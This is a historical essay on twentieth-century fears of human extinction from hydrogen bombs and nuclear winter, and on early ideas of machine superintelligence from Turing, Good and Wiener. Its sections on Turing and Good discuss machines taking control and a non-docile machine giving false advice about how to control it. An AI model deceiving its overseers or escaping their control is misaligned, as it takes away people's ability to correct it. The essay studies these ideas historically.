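The 23 men of the Japanese tuna boat *Lucky Dragon No. 5* were about 85 miles away, outside the danger zone the Americans had announced, when they saw a glow in the west. A few hours later white ash began to fall on the deck. They did not know what it was, and some brushed it off with bare hands. By the time they reached port two weeks later, they had burns and were losing their hair. The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September. The ash also fell on more than 230 Marshall Islanders and 28 American servicemen, whom the Navy evacuated over the next few days. In Japan, inspectors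 found radioactive tuna in the markets, and a petition against hydrogen bombs had gathered some 30 million signatures by the following summer.

American officials still described the danger in terms of cities. At a press conference on 31 March, Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, said a hydrogen bomb could be big enough to destroy any city. The commission did not publish a description of the fallout until February 1955, when it said the test had contaminated a cigar-shaped area of about 7,000 square miles so heavily that people there might have needed to leave or take shelter to survive. That area is more than twenty times the 314 square miles Laurence had given for blast damage from a bomb of about this size.

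Bravo made it plausible that a bomb could kill people hundreds of miles away even without a cobalt casing. It was direct evidence that one bomb could poison a region the size of New Jersey, about 7,000 square miles. That is only about one part in 8,000 of the world's land, so covering all of it would take some 8,000 such explosions, perfectly spaced. Any claim that hydrogen bombs threatened the whole human species therefore needed a further argument.

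Other critics of the tests made more modest claims. Harold Shapiro, an American, published *Experiment in Annihilation* (Laurents, 1954) that autumn, using a pseudonym for fear of McCarthyism. Despite the title, he began by describing the danger of peacetime tests as a threat to "our well-being".

### How the Manifesto gets from fallout to extinction

Bertrand Russell wrote the Manifesto, according to the National WWII Museum's *Standing against "Universal Death"*. He based it on a BBC radio talk he had given in December 1954. He had also learned from Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left Los Alamos during the war. Rotblat used Japanese analyses of ash from the Bravo test to work out that much of the bomb's energy had come from splitting uranium, which explained why it produced so much radioactive fallout.

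Einstein signed the manifesto on 11 April 1955, a week before he died. Russell sought signatories on both sides of the Cold War and recruited the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a Communist, and Leopold Infeld, who worked in Poland. Percy Bridgman, who had worried in 1946 that a bomb might ignite the sea, also signed. Niels Bohr and Otto Hahn declined. According to McMaster University's *I am gladly willing to sign your excellent statement*, all the signatories except Infeld and Joseph Rotblat had won Nobel Prizes, and the first press release left out the physicist Max Born by mistake. The Pugwash Conferences' *Manifesto* credits the statement with leading directly to the 1957 meeting of scientists in Pugwash, Nova Scotia.

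Russell first set aside the destruction of cities, which he called one of the "minor disasters" of a hydrogen war. He then argued as follows:

1. The Bikini test had shown that bombs can spread destruction over a much wider area than people had supposed.
2. Engineers could now make a bomb 2,500 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima.
3. Such a bomb, exploded near the ground or under water, sends radioactive particles into the upper air, and they come down as a deadly dust or rain like the one that fell on the Japanese fishermen.
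4. Nobody knows how far the particles might spread, but the best authorities agree that a war with many such bombs might end the human race.
5. A ban on the bombs would not hold once a war began, so governments must give up war itself.

The fourth step is the weak one. Russell gave no dose and no number of bombs, and the fishermen's case shows only the danger of early fallout, because they were close enough for the ash to reach them within hours. Particles that rise into the stratosphere take months or years to come down, and lose most of their radioactivity in that time. In 1955 the American stockpile had a total yield of under 3,000 megatons, equivalent to about 200 Bravo explosions, whereas Reines's figures implied that giving everyone a lethal dose would take around 1,300. The stockpile had passed that level by 1960. Even so, Reines's method exaggerated the danger from delayed fallout,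 because he counted radiation from the first hour onwards.

Russell presented human extinction as a possibility, not a certainty. *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto on Nuclear Weapons* (Russell and Einstein, 1955) describes humanity as a species "whose continued existence is in doubt". The heading of that copy says the war "might possibly" end the human race, where other copies have "might quite possibly". Russell added that none of the experts would call the worst results certain, but he asked governments to act because nobody could rule them out. The 1946 report on igniting the air, by contrast, gave every unknown its worst value and still found that the fire would go out.

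Russell had less support for his claims that the experts' views did not depend on their politics and that "the men who know most are the most gloomy". Bacher knew as much as almost anyone and had dismissed the talk of worldwide poisoning as a scare story. Teller had written in the 1940s, in a line that Laurence quotes, that a war with greatly improved weapons might "endanger the survival of man". By 1958 he was campaigning to continue nuclear tests and telling the public that their fallout was a very small danger. He did not contradict himself, since test fallout and a world war are different questions, but his emphasis had changed along with his politics.

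### Von Neumann's list of dangers

A month before the Manifesto, John von Neumann, who had just joined the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, published "Can We Survive Technology?" in *Fortune*. Like Russell, he thought humanity faced a crisis, but he thought its root was the growing scale of technology rather than the bomb. He argued that people had coped with more powerful technology for centuries by spreading out over more territory, but that by the 1950s its effects had grown to the size of the Earth, leaving no room to expand.

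His examples included nuclear weapons, cheap nuclear energy, automation, faster communications and control of the climate. He wrote that burning coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit, and that people might one day warm it on purpose by darkening the polar ice so that it absorbed more sunlight. He expected such projects to entangle countries' affairs even more thoroughly than the threat of nuclear war had.

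John von Neumann rejected bans because he thought useful and harmful techniques were too closely linked to separate. "For progress there is no cure," he wrote. He thought humanity would probably survive, as it had survived earlier tests, and he could recommend only "patience, flexibility, intelligence".

The essay is the best evidence of what von Neumann, the one man central to both technologies, feared in 1955. He discusses computers under automation, as a source of rapid economic change. He does not suggest that machines might outthink people or escape their control, although he was already working on a comparison between computers and the brain. The title refers to survival, but most of the essay is about political instability and war, and he never argues that everyone would die.

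### Polls and *On the Beach*

The American public learned about fallout slowly. In a Gallup poll in the spring of 1955, only 17 per cent could correctly explain what the word meant. Two years later, 52 per cent thought fallout from tests was a real danger, and 63 per cent wanted the United States to stop testing hydrogen bombs if other countries did the same. In 1959, 64 per cent of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem. These figures show widespread fear of radiation and war, but not how many people expected the human race to die out.

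Many people encountered that idea in fiction. In Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* (1957), a war fought with cobalt bombs has killed everyone in the northern hemisphere. The people of Melbourne wait for the radiation to drift south, and their government hands out suicide pills. Shute needed cobalt because ordinary fallout would have lost most of its radioactivity before reaching Melbourne. The novel sold millions of copies, and newspapers serialised it. Stanley Kramer's film adaptation opened in some eighteen cities, including Moscow, on the same day in December 1959. President Eisenhower's cabinet discussed how to respond, and officials prepared answers explaining that a real war would not kill everyone.

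The officials were probably right about the science. But readers could not easily tell a cobalt bomb, which nobody had built, from the hydrogen bombs that air forces already had.

### Herman Kahn's reply

Herman Kahn, a physicist and strategist at RAND, gave the fullest reply in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He complained that people treated nuclear war as a single outcome, the end of everything, and so never asked how one war might differ from another. One of his tables lists what he called "tragic but distinguishable postwar states" for the United States:

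| Americans killed | Years for the economy to recover |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 |
| 5 million | 2 |
| 10 million | 5 |
| 20 million | 10 |
| 40 million | 20 |
| 80 million | 50 |
| 160 million | 100 |

The United States then had about 180 million people, so even the last row leaves some 20 million survivors. To argue that the country could recover, Kahn divided it into an "A country" of the fifty to a hundred largest cities, which an attack might destroy, and a "B country" of everything else. He thought the B country had enough people, skills and industry to rebuild the cities in about ten years. He accepted that more children would be born with genetic defects, but concluded that the war would not rule out "normal and happy lives for the majority of survivors and their descendants".

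The mathematician James Newman, reviewing the book in *Scientific American*, called it a moral tract on mass murder, which criticized Kahn's attitude but did not dispute his numbers. The more damaging criticism is that the right-hand column was largely guesswork. Kahn studied blast, fallout and lost factories mostly one at a time, and assumed that the survivors would still have a working government and would cooperate. If hunger, disease and political breakdown made each other worse, 80 million deaths might lead to permanent collapse instead of fifty years of hardship. He also knew nothing about the effect of smoke on the climate. Still, he was right that a war could kill tens of millions without threatening the species, though he thought engineers could build a "Doomsday Machine" to kill everyone.

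### Nuclear winter and literal extinction

In December 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues described a new danger from nuclear war in the journal *Science*. Burning cities would send up huge amounts of black smoke, which could block sunlight for months if it rose into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out. They calculated that after a war of several thousand megatons, temperatures in the interiors of continents could fall to between −15 and −25 °C, even in summer. They called this nuclear winter. In a companion paper, Paul Ehrlich and other biologists wrote that the extinction of *Homo sapiens* "cannot be excluded".

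The first model treated the atmosphere as a single column over land and left out the warming effect of the oceans. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and found much milder cooling. They judged the chance of the worst global outcomes to be vanishingly small but still expected serious damage to harvests.

Later studies renewed concern about nuclear war, this time because of cooling and famine. Alan Robock and colleagues calculated in 2007 that 150 million tonnes of soot would cool the world by an average of 7 to 8 °C. The effect would last for years because sunlight would heat the soot and lift it higher. In 2022 Lili Xia, Robock and others used such results in models of crops and fisheries. Assuming that international food trade stopped, they estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five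 billion people within two years, and that one between India and Pakistan could starve more than two billion. Australia and New Zealand fared much better in the models than most countries.

All of these results depend on how much soot reaches the stratosphere, and researchers disagree about that. In 2018, a Los Alamos group modelled the fires from a hypothetical war between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot would stay low enough for rain to remove it. Congress asked for an independent review, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The review committee set out four scenarios, with 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead, but ran no models of its own and did not say what each war would do to the climate. It found that scientists understand the climate fairly well but know much less about what would burn in a modern city, how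 high the smoke would rise and how societies would react, and that these uncertainties compound at each step.

The National Academies also concluded that plausible wars now involve far fewer and smaller explosions than the studies of the 1980s assumed. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists as divided. The panel urged researchers at the study's launch to pay less attention to extreme cases, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. That advice is sensible for military planners, but following it would leave Russell's question unanswered, because extinction is an extreme case. The study also excluded fallout, the mechanism Russell had relied on.

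None of this work supports the claim that a nuclear war would probably kill everyone. Even under the estimate of five billion deaths, more than a billion people would survive. When the researcher Carl Shulman asked Luke Oman, one of Robock's co-authors, how likely the 150-million-tonne case was to leave no survivors, Oman put the chance between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. That is one scientist's judgement, and it does not cover unknown effects or weapons designed to kill everyone. The evidence for mass death on an unprecedented scale is much stronger. Climate models cannot settle whether the survivors could rebuild, which is a historical and political question.

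### Weart and Boyer on nuclear fear

Many people came to associate the bomb with extinction, though that was always an unlikely result. Spencer Weart, a physicist who became a historian, argued in *Nuclear Fear* (1988) that people understood the bomb through images of world destruction that existed before it. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy, who had helped explain radioactivity, compared the Earth to a storehouse "stuffed with explosives" that a detonator might set off. According to Laurence, the chemist Francis Aston warned in a 1922 lecture in Philadelphia that an experiment with hydrogen might turn the Earth into a new star. Weart traced such ideas back to much older stories in which a man who meddles with forbidden secrets destroys the world, sometimes so that a better one can follow.

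Weart's account helps explain why people feared that nuclear weapons would end the world, but not why that fear grew when it did. The stories were just as familiar in 1948, when far fewer people were talking about extinction. His account also leaves open whether the fear was justified, since a new weapon could turn out to do what the old stories described.

Boyer explains the timing better. He finds three waves of fear: in the years just after Hiroshima, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, and in the early 1980s. The second began with the Bravo tests, when people learned that strontium-90, which can cause cancer, was getting into pastures and milk. Campaigners turned this fear into pressure for the 1963 treaty that moved American, Soviet and British tests underground. By 1964 the share of Americans who named nuclear war as the most urgent problem had dropped from 64 to 16 per cent, although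 the missiles were still there. *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace* describes the whole period since 1945 as a "permanent Age of Anxiety", which is hard to reconcile with a drop of that size.

Boyer argues that the arms race and the anti-Soviet mood of the late 1940s, which most of the campaigning scientists hated, came partly from the fear that those scientists had encouraged. Frightened people could decide that they needed more bombs than the other side rather than international control. Boyer probably overstates the scientists' influence, since Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a Soviet bomb in August 1945, before their campaign began. But the split among Truman's advisers in 1949 supports the narrower point that alarm about the same weapon can lead to opposite policies.

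## Turing and Good on machines more intelligent than people

In 1950, the year Szilard described the cobalt bomb, Alan Turing explained what an original mind does by comparing it to an atomic reactor. Turing and the statistician I. J. Good had broken German codes together at Bletchley Park during the war. Afterwards they were among the very few scientists who publicly discussed what would happen if machines became more intelligent than people. Wiener also criticized intelligent machines, but his warnings did not depend on machines surpassing people.

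### An idea as a neutron

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing expected that in about fifty years a computer with a memory of a billion binary digits would play well enough to fool an average interrogator at least 30 per cent of the time after five minutes of questioning.

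Turing then took up an objection that Ada Lovelace had made in the 1840s, that a machine can only do what we tell it to do. If she was right, a machine would respond once to an idea put into it and then stop, like a piano string struck by a hammer. He also compared the machine to an atomic pile, as people then called a nuclear reactor. A neutron that enters a pile below the critical size causes a disturbance that dies away. In a large enough pile, the disturbance keeps growing "until the whole pile is destroyed".

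Turing thought most human minds were "subcritical", meaning that an idea presented to one produces on average less than one idea in reply. He thought a few were "supercritical" and could turn a single idea into a whole theory. Animals' minds seemed to him very definitely subcritical. He asked whether a machine could be supercritical.

The average number of ideas in reply is the multiplication factor, k. Turing gave no figures, but suppose someone puts 100 ideas into each of two minds. In the first, each idea prompts 0.9 new ones on average, and in the second 1.1:

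| Generation | New ideas at k = 0.9 | New ideas at k = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 110 |
| 10 | 35 | 259 |
| 50 | 0.5 | about 11,700 |
| 100 | 0.003 | about 1.4 million |

The two minds produce similar numbers of ideas after one generation, but after ten the second is producing seven times as many as the first. The first mind's 100 ideas still lead to about 900 more before they run out.

Turing used the atomic pile to illustrate originality, not danger. In his comparison, ideas multiply inside one mind, and no machine builds another. He did not claim much for the comparison, calling it one of his "recitations tending to produce belief" rather than an argument.

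Turing proposed building a machine that learns. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people would need about fifty years to write a billion digits by hand. He thought it would be quicker to write a simple program resembling a child's mind and then educate it, partly with rewards and punishments. The experimenter would try different versions and keep the best, as in evolution, but could also work out the cause of a weakness and correct it directly. Turing noted that the machine's teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what went on inside it. He meant this as a reply to Lovelace, since people can hardly have dictated behaviour they do not understand, and he did not describe it as a hazard.

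### The broadcasts of 1951

Turing (1951) went further in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. He asked listeners to assume that intelligent machines were possible. Once machines had begun to think, he said, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage, therefore, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

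His other talk that year was one of five by British computing pioneers, which Jones describes in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*. Turing said that people might manage to keep the machines subservient, for instance by cutting off their electricity at crucial moments, but that the human species would still feel "greatly humbled". He said that pigs or rats might also overtake us one day, but that nobody worries about them because evolution is so slow. He thought the danger from machines was closer, "remote but not astronomically remote", and that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

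Butler had first published his idea in 1863, in "Darwin among the Machines", and expanded it in his satirical novel *Erewhon* in 1872. He treated machines as a kind of species that was evolving much faster than plants or animals and might displace human beings. The people in the novel find this so convincing that they destroy most of their machines. Turing's mother recalled that he was particularly fond of the book as a young man, and thought it might have started him thinking about building an intelligent machine. Turing cited its chapters on machines in his 1950 paper. The idea that machines might take over, which he got from Butler, is therefore some eighty years older than the atomic bomb.

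### Was Turing joking?

Turing liked to tease, and people disagreed from the start about how seriously to take him. In June 1949 he told *The Times* that a sonnet written by a machine would be better appreciated by another machine. The *British Medical Journal* assumed he did not mean this "to be taken too seriously". Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk, was alarmed enough to write to *The Times* urging "responsible scientists" to dissociate themselves from Turing's programme.

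Scholars have been just as divided about the broadcasts. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, called the passages about machines taking control "comic-strip stuff". The philosopher Diane Proudfoot thinks Turing was gently mocking people who panic about machines, though with a "serious edge". Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges saw in him something of Frankenstein and "the proud irresponsibility of pure science".

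The broadcasts can also be read as satire of intellectuals, who Turing said would oppose intelligent machines because they feared for their jobs. In 1947 he had told the London Mathematical Society that machines would eventually replace both the "masters" who planned a computer's programs and the "servants" who fed it cards. On this reading, he believed intelligent machines would come and rather looked forward to their effect on people who valued themselves for being clever.

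Turing made much the same argument every year from 1947 to 1951, to mathematicians, to philosophers, in a laboratory report and on the radio. This repetition is the best evidence that he was serious about the prediction. But he didn't ask anyone to stop or regulate the work, and he predicted humiliation and a loss of control rather than death. Muehlhauser (2012) includes his remark about machines taking control in a history of the idea of AI risk. A permanent loss of control could count as an existential risk under the 2002 definition, but that classification came later, and Turing did not say that machines might cause human extinction.

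### Von Neumann's "singularity"

In his 1958 memoir *John von Neumann*, Ulam recalled a conversation with his late friend about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as we know them. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a formula stops giving sensible answers. For example, 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, and has no value at zero. People often cite Ulam's remark as another early prediction of runaway AI, but it has less to do with AI than Turing's broadcasts do.

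Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who later popularised the word "singularity", wrote in *Technological Singularity* that von Neumann's remark seemed to be about normal progress, not superhuman intellect. Von Neumann's 1955 essay for *Fortune* supports Vinge's reading, since it describes technology outgrowing the Earth but doesn't mention machines that outthink people.

The wording is also uncertain because Ulam was paraphrasing a private conversation with von Neumann, who had since died. In a letter to Oppenheimer that accompanied the first draft, Ulam (1957) said he had written the article "in haste", although he still had time to correct it. The remark is decent evidence that von Neumann expected technology to transform human life beyond recognition, but not that he expected machines to do this on their own.

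### Good's "explosion", 1951–62

According to Barrat in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Turing and Good had discussed intelligent machines at Bletchley Park, often over chess. Good soon added an idea missing from both Turing's atomic pile analogy and his broadcasts, that machines could improve machines. In *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines*, Good (1951) suggested that a machine would probably go from being our intellectual inferior to our superior once it could "do its own programming".

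Good developed the point in a lecture to IBM researchers on 17 December 1958, printed as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). Most of the lecture was about networks of artificial neurons. Near the end, he supposed that somebody had built a good enough machine, perhaps for $100 million. Its owners could use it to design a better one, and he thought an "explosion" would clearly follow. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. The result might be a Utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. He said the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings.

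So at least one scientist in the 1950s did name human extinction as a possible result of AI. But Good mentioned extermination in a single sentence of a technical lecture and did not explain how or why the machines would kill anyone, whereas Russell had held a press conference about hydrogen bombs.

Good's vocabulary seems to come from nuclear physics. He thought no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was "somewhere near to the critical size". If so, the world would pass very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many. He favoured simulating intelligence on ordinary computers because this would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. Turing had used "critical size" for the atomic pile in a paper that Good knew, but Good mentioned neither a pile nor a bomb, so the borrowing is a reasonable guess. In *The Social Implications of Artificial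 Intelligence* (Good, 1962), he explained that by "explosive" he meant only "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science".

In the 1962 essay, Good described the route in more detail. He thought the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Reaching the intelligence of a human baby would then mainly require many times more money, and reaching that of a baby Newton would cost only a little extra. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. He guessed the date would be 1978.

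Good wanted there to be eventually only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. This resembles the 1946 American plan to put atomic energy under an international authority, though Good was more hopeful than the plan's negotiators had reason to be. If the United States and the Soviet Union each built a machine, he expected the two to meet at a summit, perhaps by satellite, and decide to join together.

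### The argument of 1965

Good's best-known version takes up one paragraph of Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines. There would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
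4. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The first step of Good's argument is a definition and the second is hard to deny, but the third needs more support than Good gave it. If people build the best machine they can, and it is better than they are at designing machines, then it can design something better than itself, as long as something better is possible. An explosion requires more than this one improvement. Each later machine must also design a better one, without the improvements becoming too small or too slow. Good's definition compares the machine only with people, not with its successors, so it doesn't show that the improvements would continue in this way.

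Good defended the assumption that a machine could exceed human intelligence. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good answered that if anyone could build such a machine, one that cost twice as much would probably be ultraintelligent. The factor of two was a guess, but it is more plausible that nothing special stops machines at the level of a clever person.

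The condition in the fourth step is strange because it relies on the machine to tell people how to control it. If the machine were not docile, it could give false advice, and people might not be clever enough to notice. Good did not say how to ensure that the machine would be docile. Barrat points out that writers who quote the paragraph almost always omit this condition, and so omit Good's acknowledgement that people might not know how to control what they had built.

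Good took an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and suggested valuing the machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes". But he added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value might be negative, because the human race could become redundant.

Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, but no one did. His prediction about the method was more accurate. He expected the first such machine to contain a very large artificial neural network that learned language and responded to positive and negative reinforcement. Developers now train the leading AI systems in broadly this way.

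### From "survival" to "extinction"

Good opened his 1965 paper with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He did not defend this at length, but he wrote later in the paper that such a machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and that machines might solve problems created by "microbes and men". Barrat infers that Good had the nuclear arms race in mind, along with war and pollution. The dates fit, since Good gave the first of the talks behind the paper in October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis. If Barrat is right, Good was proposing AI as a defence against the dangers the bomb had created.

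Good later changed his mind. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him an award and asked for a short biography, which he wrote in the third person. It wasn't read at the ceremony, but after Good's death Barrat got a copy from Leslie Pendleton, Good's longtime assistant. In it, Good recalled the opening sentence of his paper as words from the Cold War and wrote that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He believed that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and added, "He thinks we are lemmings."

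Good had mentioned extermination forty years earlier and had said in 1965 that the machine's value might be negative, so this was less of a U-turn than it seemed to Barrat, who had thought of him as an optimist. Good seems to have changed his opinion of governments more than of machines. In 1962 he imagined American and Soviet machines merging peacefully, but by 1998 he expected rivalry between countries to prevent anyone from holding back. In the brief note, Good writes only that he "suspects" extinction, so it records a private judgement rather than a worked-out argument.

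### If each improvement is smaller than the last

The main objection to Good's third step is that intelligence may run into diminishing returns. Designers usually find the easy improvements first, so each new machine might be better at design than the last and still make a smaller improvement, because the remaining problems are harder.

The arithmetic of chain reactions makes the disagreement clear. Let k now stand for the size of one improvement divided by the size of the improvement before it. Suppose the first self-designed machine gains 10 points on some scale of ability. If k is below 1, the gains shrink, and however many generations follow, they add up to no more than

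total gain = 10 ÷ (1 − k)

| k | Total gain after 10 generations | Total gain after 50 generations | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 65 | 99 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 159 | about 11,600 | None |

In 1962 Good discussed the objection that machine intelligence might have a "ceiling". He suggested that a brain with too many neurons might become impossible to organise, like a business that has grown too large, but he thought a ceiling was unlikely. In a note below Good's essay, an editor of the book warned that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would make slow progress.

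Later critics have given other reasons for expecting k to fall. Jeff Hawkins, who invented the PalmPilot, argues that there are limits to how big and fast computers can be, so self-improving machines would reach the same end point as ordinary progress, only somewhat sooner. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a standard AI textbook, observe that technologies tend to follow an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. In a 2017 survey of machine-learning researchers, 29 per cent thought Good's argument was likely to be broadly correct, 21 per cent put the chance at about even, and 50 per cent thought it unlikely. The survey predates the large language models of the 2020s, so it is a poor guide to what researchers think now.

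With diminishing returns, growth would have a limit, but that limit could still be far above the human level. If each gain is 0.9 times the previous one (k = 0.9), the gains add up to ten times the first, which could be an enormous lead. In a fission bomb, k also soon falls below 1, but by then the bomb has released enough energy to destroy a city. The limit for machines depends on both k and the size of the first gain, and both are unknown.

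Each neutron generation in a bomb takes about as long as the last, but more capable machines might finish each redesign faster. If the first redesign took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, the number of redesigns would grow without limit as the two-year mark approached, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. But greater intelligence can only partly reduce the time needed to build chips and run experiments, and harder problems could make each redesign slower instead.

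### Claims in 2026 that the explosion has begun

Some leaders of AI companies think the process has begun. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", and in October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that it had started that year. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said more cautiously that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity".

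These remarks are weak evidence for Good's argument. All three men helped to found companies that build AI, so they know the work closely but also benefit if people believe it is moving fast. They may also mean different things by "singularity". Vinge reserved the word for the arrival of superhuman intelligence, while other writers use it for any radical change that technology brings. Altman described one long exponential curve with no single tipping point, which is more gradual than Good's very short transition.

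Good's argument requires machines to design better machines. He treated this as one activity, but it is several. Somebody has to think of a new idea, write the code, run the tests and judge whether the results support the idea. If machines could do only some of these tasks, people would still limit the speed of the whole process. For example, if a new model takes a year to develop and half of that is programming, instant programming would only cut the time to six months.

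Researchers could test the hardest part, having the idea, by asking an AI system to reinvent a training method that people had already found but the system had never seen. If the system matched the human method, it would show that it could contribute more than programming. A failure would be harder to interpret, since a stronger system might succeed a few months later.

Even a clear result would not give a value for k, because the test would compare a machine's invention with a human one and not with the machine's own previous improvement. If the system achieved half the improvement of the human method, for example, that would not mean that k is 0.5. To estimate k, researchers would have to let one AI system develop its successor with little human help, let that successor develop another, and compare the two gains. No public experiment seems to have done this.

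## Norbert Wiener's warnings about automation and war machines

Turing and Good wrote about machines that would become more intelligent than people. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, thought a machine could do great harm long before it reached that level, if people gave it the wrong goal and it worked too fast for them to follow. He connected computers with nuclear war more directly than any other early writer, and his views grew out of his own work on weapons.

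### The anti-aircraft predictor, 1940–43

In September 1940, during the German air raids on Britain, Wiener offered his services to Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research. Wiener took up anti-aircraft fire. A shell could take 20 seconds to reach a high-flying bomber, so gunners had to aim where the plane would be by then.

Most existing devices assumed that the plane would fly straight. In reports collected as *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control*, Wiener (1942) compared his own method with a simple one of this kind, which drew a line through the plane's position ten seconds ago and its position now, and extended it by 20 seconds:

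predicted position = 3 × position now − 2 × position ten seconds ago

If the plane has gone from 1,000 yards to 2,000 yards in ten seconds, the rule predicts 4,000 yards. But the rule triples any error in the latest reading and fails if the pilot turns.

Wiener's method took one reading for each of the past ten seconds and multiplied each by its own weight. To find the weights, he used the record of an earlier flight to calculate how closely the plane's movement at one moment matched its movement one second later, two seconds later and so on. The more regular these patterns were, the more accurately the plane's future movement could be predicted from its past movement. He then solved for the weights that minimized the average squared distance between the predicted and actual positions.

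Wiener's engineer was Julian Bigelow, who later built von Neumann's computer in Princeton. To imitate an aircraft's track in the laboratory, Bigelow had clockwork move a spot of light across a wall while a person chased it with a second spot. The person's control set the second spot's speed instead of its position and was designed to feel misleading, so nobody could follow the light accurately. An electrical circuit then predicted the person's errors from earlier runs. *The Ontology of the Enemy*, an interview (Najafi and Galison, 2003), describes how officials who saw the machine found its predictions, a few seconds ahead, uncanny.

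Real aircraft were harder to predict. In January 1943 Wiener reported a comparison based on two test flights, counting a burst within 40 yards of the plane as a hit. The hits were calculations from the recorded flight paths, since nobody fired at the planes:

| Test flight | Straight line from a fixed starting point | Straight line from the last ten seconds | Straight line with Wiener's statistical correction |
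|---|---|---|---|
| 303 | 6 hits | 22 hits | 23 hits |
| 304 | 35 hits | 55 hits | 49 hits |

The simple ten-second rule scored 77 hits in all, compared with 72 for Wiener's much more elaborate method. He thought the main reason was that a plane had too much opportunity to change course in 20 seconds. He recommended studying many more flights, but did not expect the work to help in the current war.

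The predictor failed as a weapon, but it led Wiener to conclude that he could describe the pilot, the gunner and the gun in the same terms, as feedback devices. A pilot compares the plane's course with the one he wants and corrects the difference, and a gunner does the same with his aim. In 1943 Wiener and two colleagues defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour that an observer can interpret as directed towards a goal. The philosopher Richard Taylor objected that this covered almost anything, even a clock that happens to break down at midnight on New Year's Eve. The definition was loose, but it let Wiener discuss a machine's purpose without claiming that the machine had a mind.

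### "A Scientist Rebels"

After the war, a researcher at a large aircraft company asked Wiener for a copy of one of his wartime papers for work on guided missiles. He refused in a letter that the *Atlantic Monthly* published in January 1947 (Triclot, 2006, *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics*).

In the letter, *A Scientist Rebels*, Wiener (1947) argued that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that supplying scientific information was not necessarily innocent. He thought guided missiles could only "kill foreign civilians indiscriminately" and would do nothing to protect Americans. He had learned from the atomic scientists' experience that researchers who work on weapons end up giving unlimited power to the people they least trust with it. He said he did not expect to publish more work that could do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists". The same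 year, he refused to speak at a Harvard symposium on computers because of their military uses.

Wiener admitted that the company could get the paper elsewhere and that his refusal was a token protest. In *Pure Science*, a column in the Trotskyist newspaper *Labor Action*, Fenwick (1947) called the refusal honourable but of limited use. Its main effect was probably publicity, which Wiener wanted because he hoped other scientists would decide for themselves what to do in his position. The letter is about the killing of civilians and the militarisation of science, and he did not warn in it that missiles or computers might end the human race.

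### The factory without employees

Wiener's next warning was about jobs. In *Cybernetics* (1948) he compared two industrial revolutions. The first had devalued the human arm, because no labourer could live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. The second would devalue the brain, at least for simple and routine decisions. Skilled scientists and administrators might keep their value, but the average person would have "nothing to sell that it is worth anyone's money to buy". He had already tried to warn union officials, but found them unprepared for questions beyond wages and working conditions. In an extract in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he calls the moral position of scientists like himself "not very comfortable".

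On 13 August 1949 he tried again, writing to Walter Reuther, the president of the car workers' union. The letter, reprinted as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (Wiener, 1949), describes how such a factory would work. Thermometers, photoelectric cells and other instruments would feed readings into a small, cheap computer. The computer would move shafts that drove the machinery, and other sensors would send the shafts' positions back to it so that it could correct its errors. Engineers could adapt the same equipment to many industries by loading different instructions.

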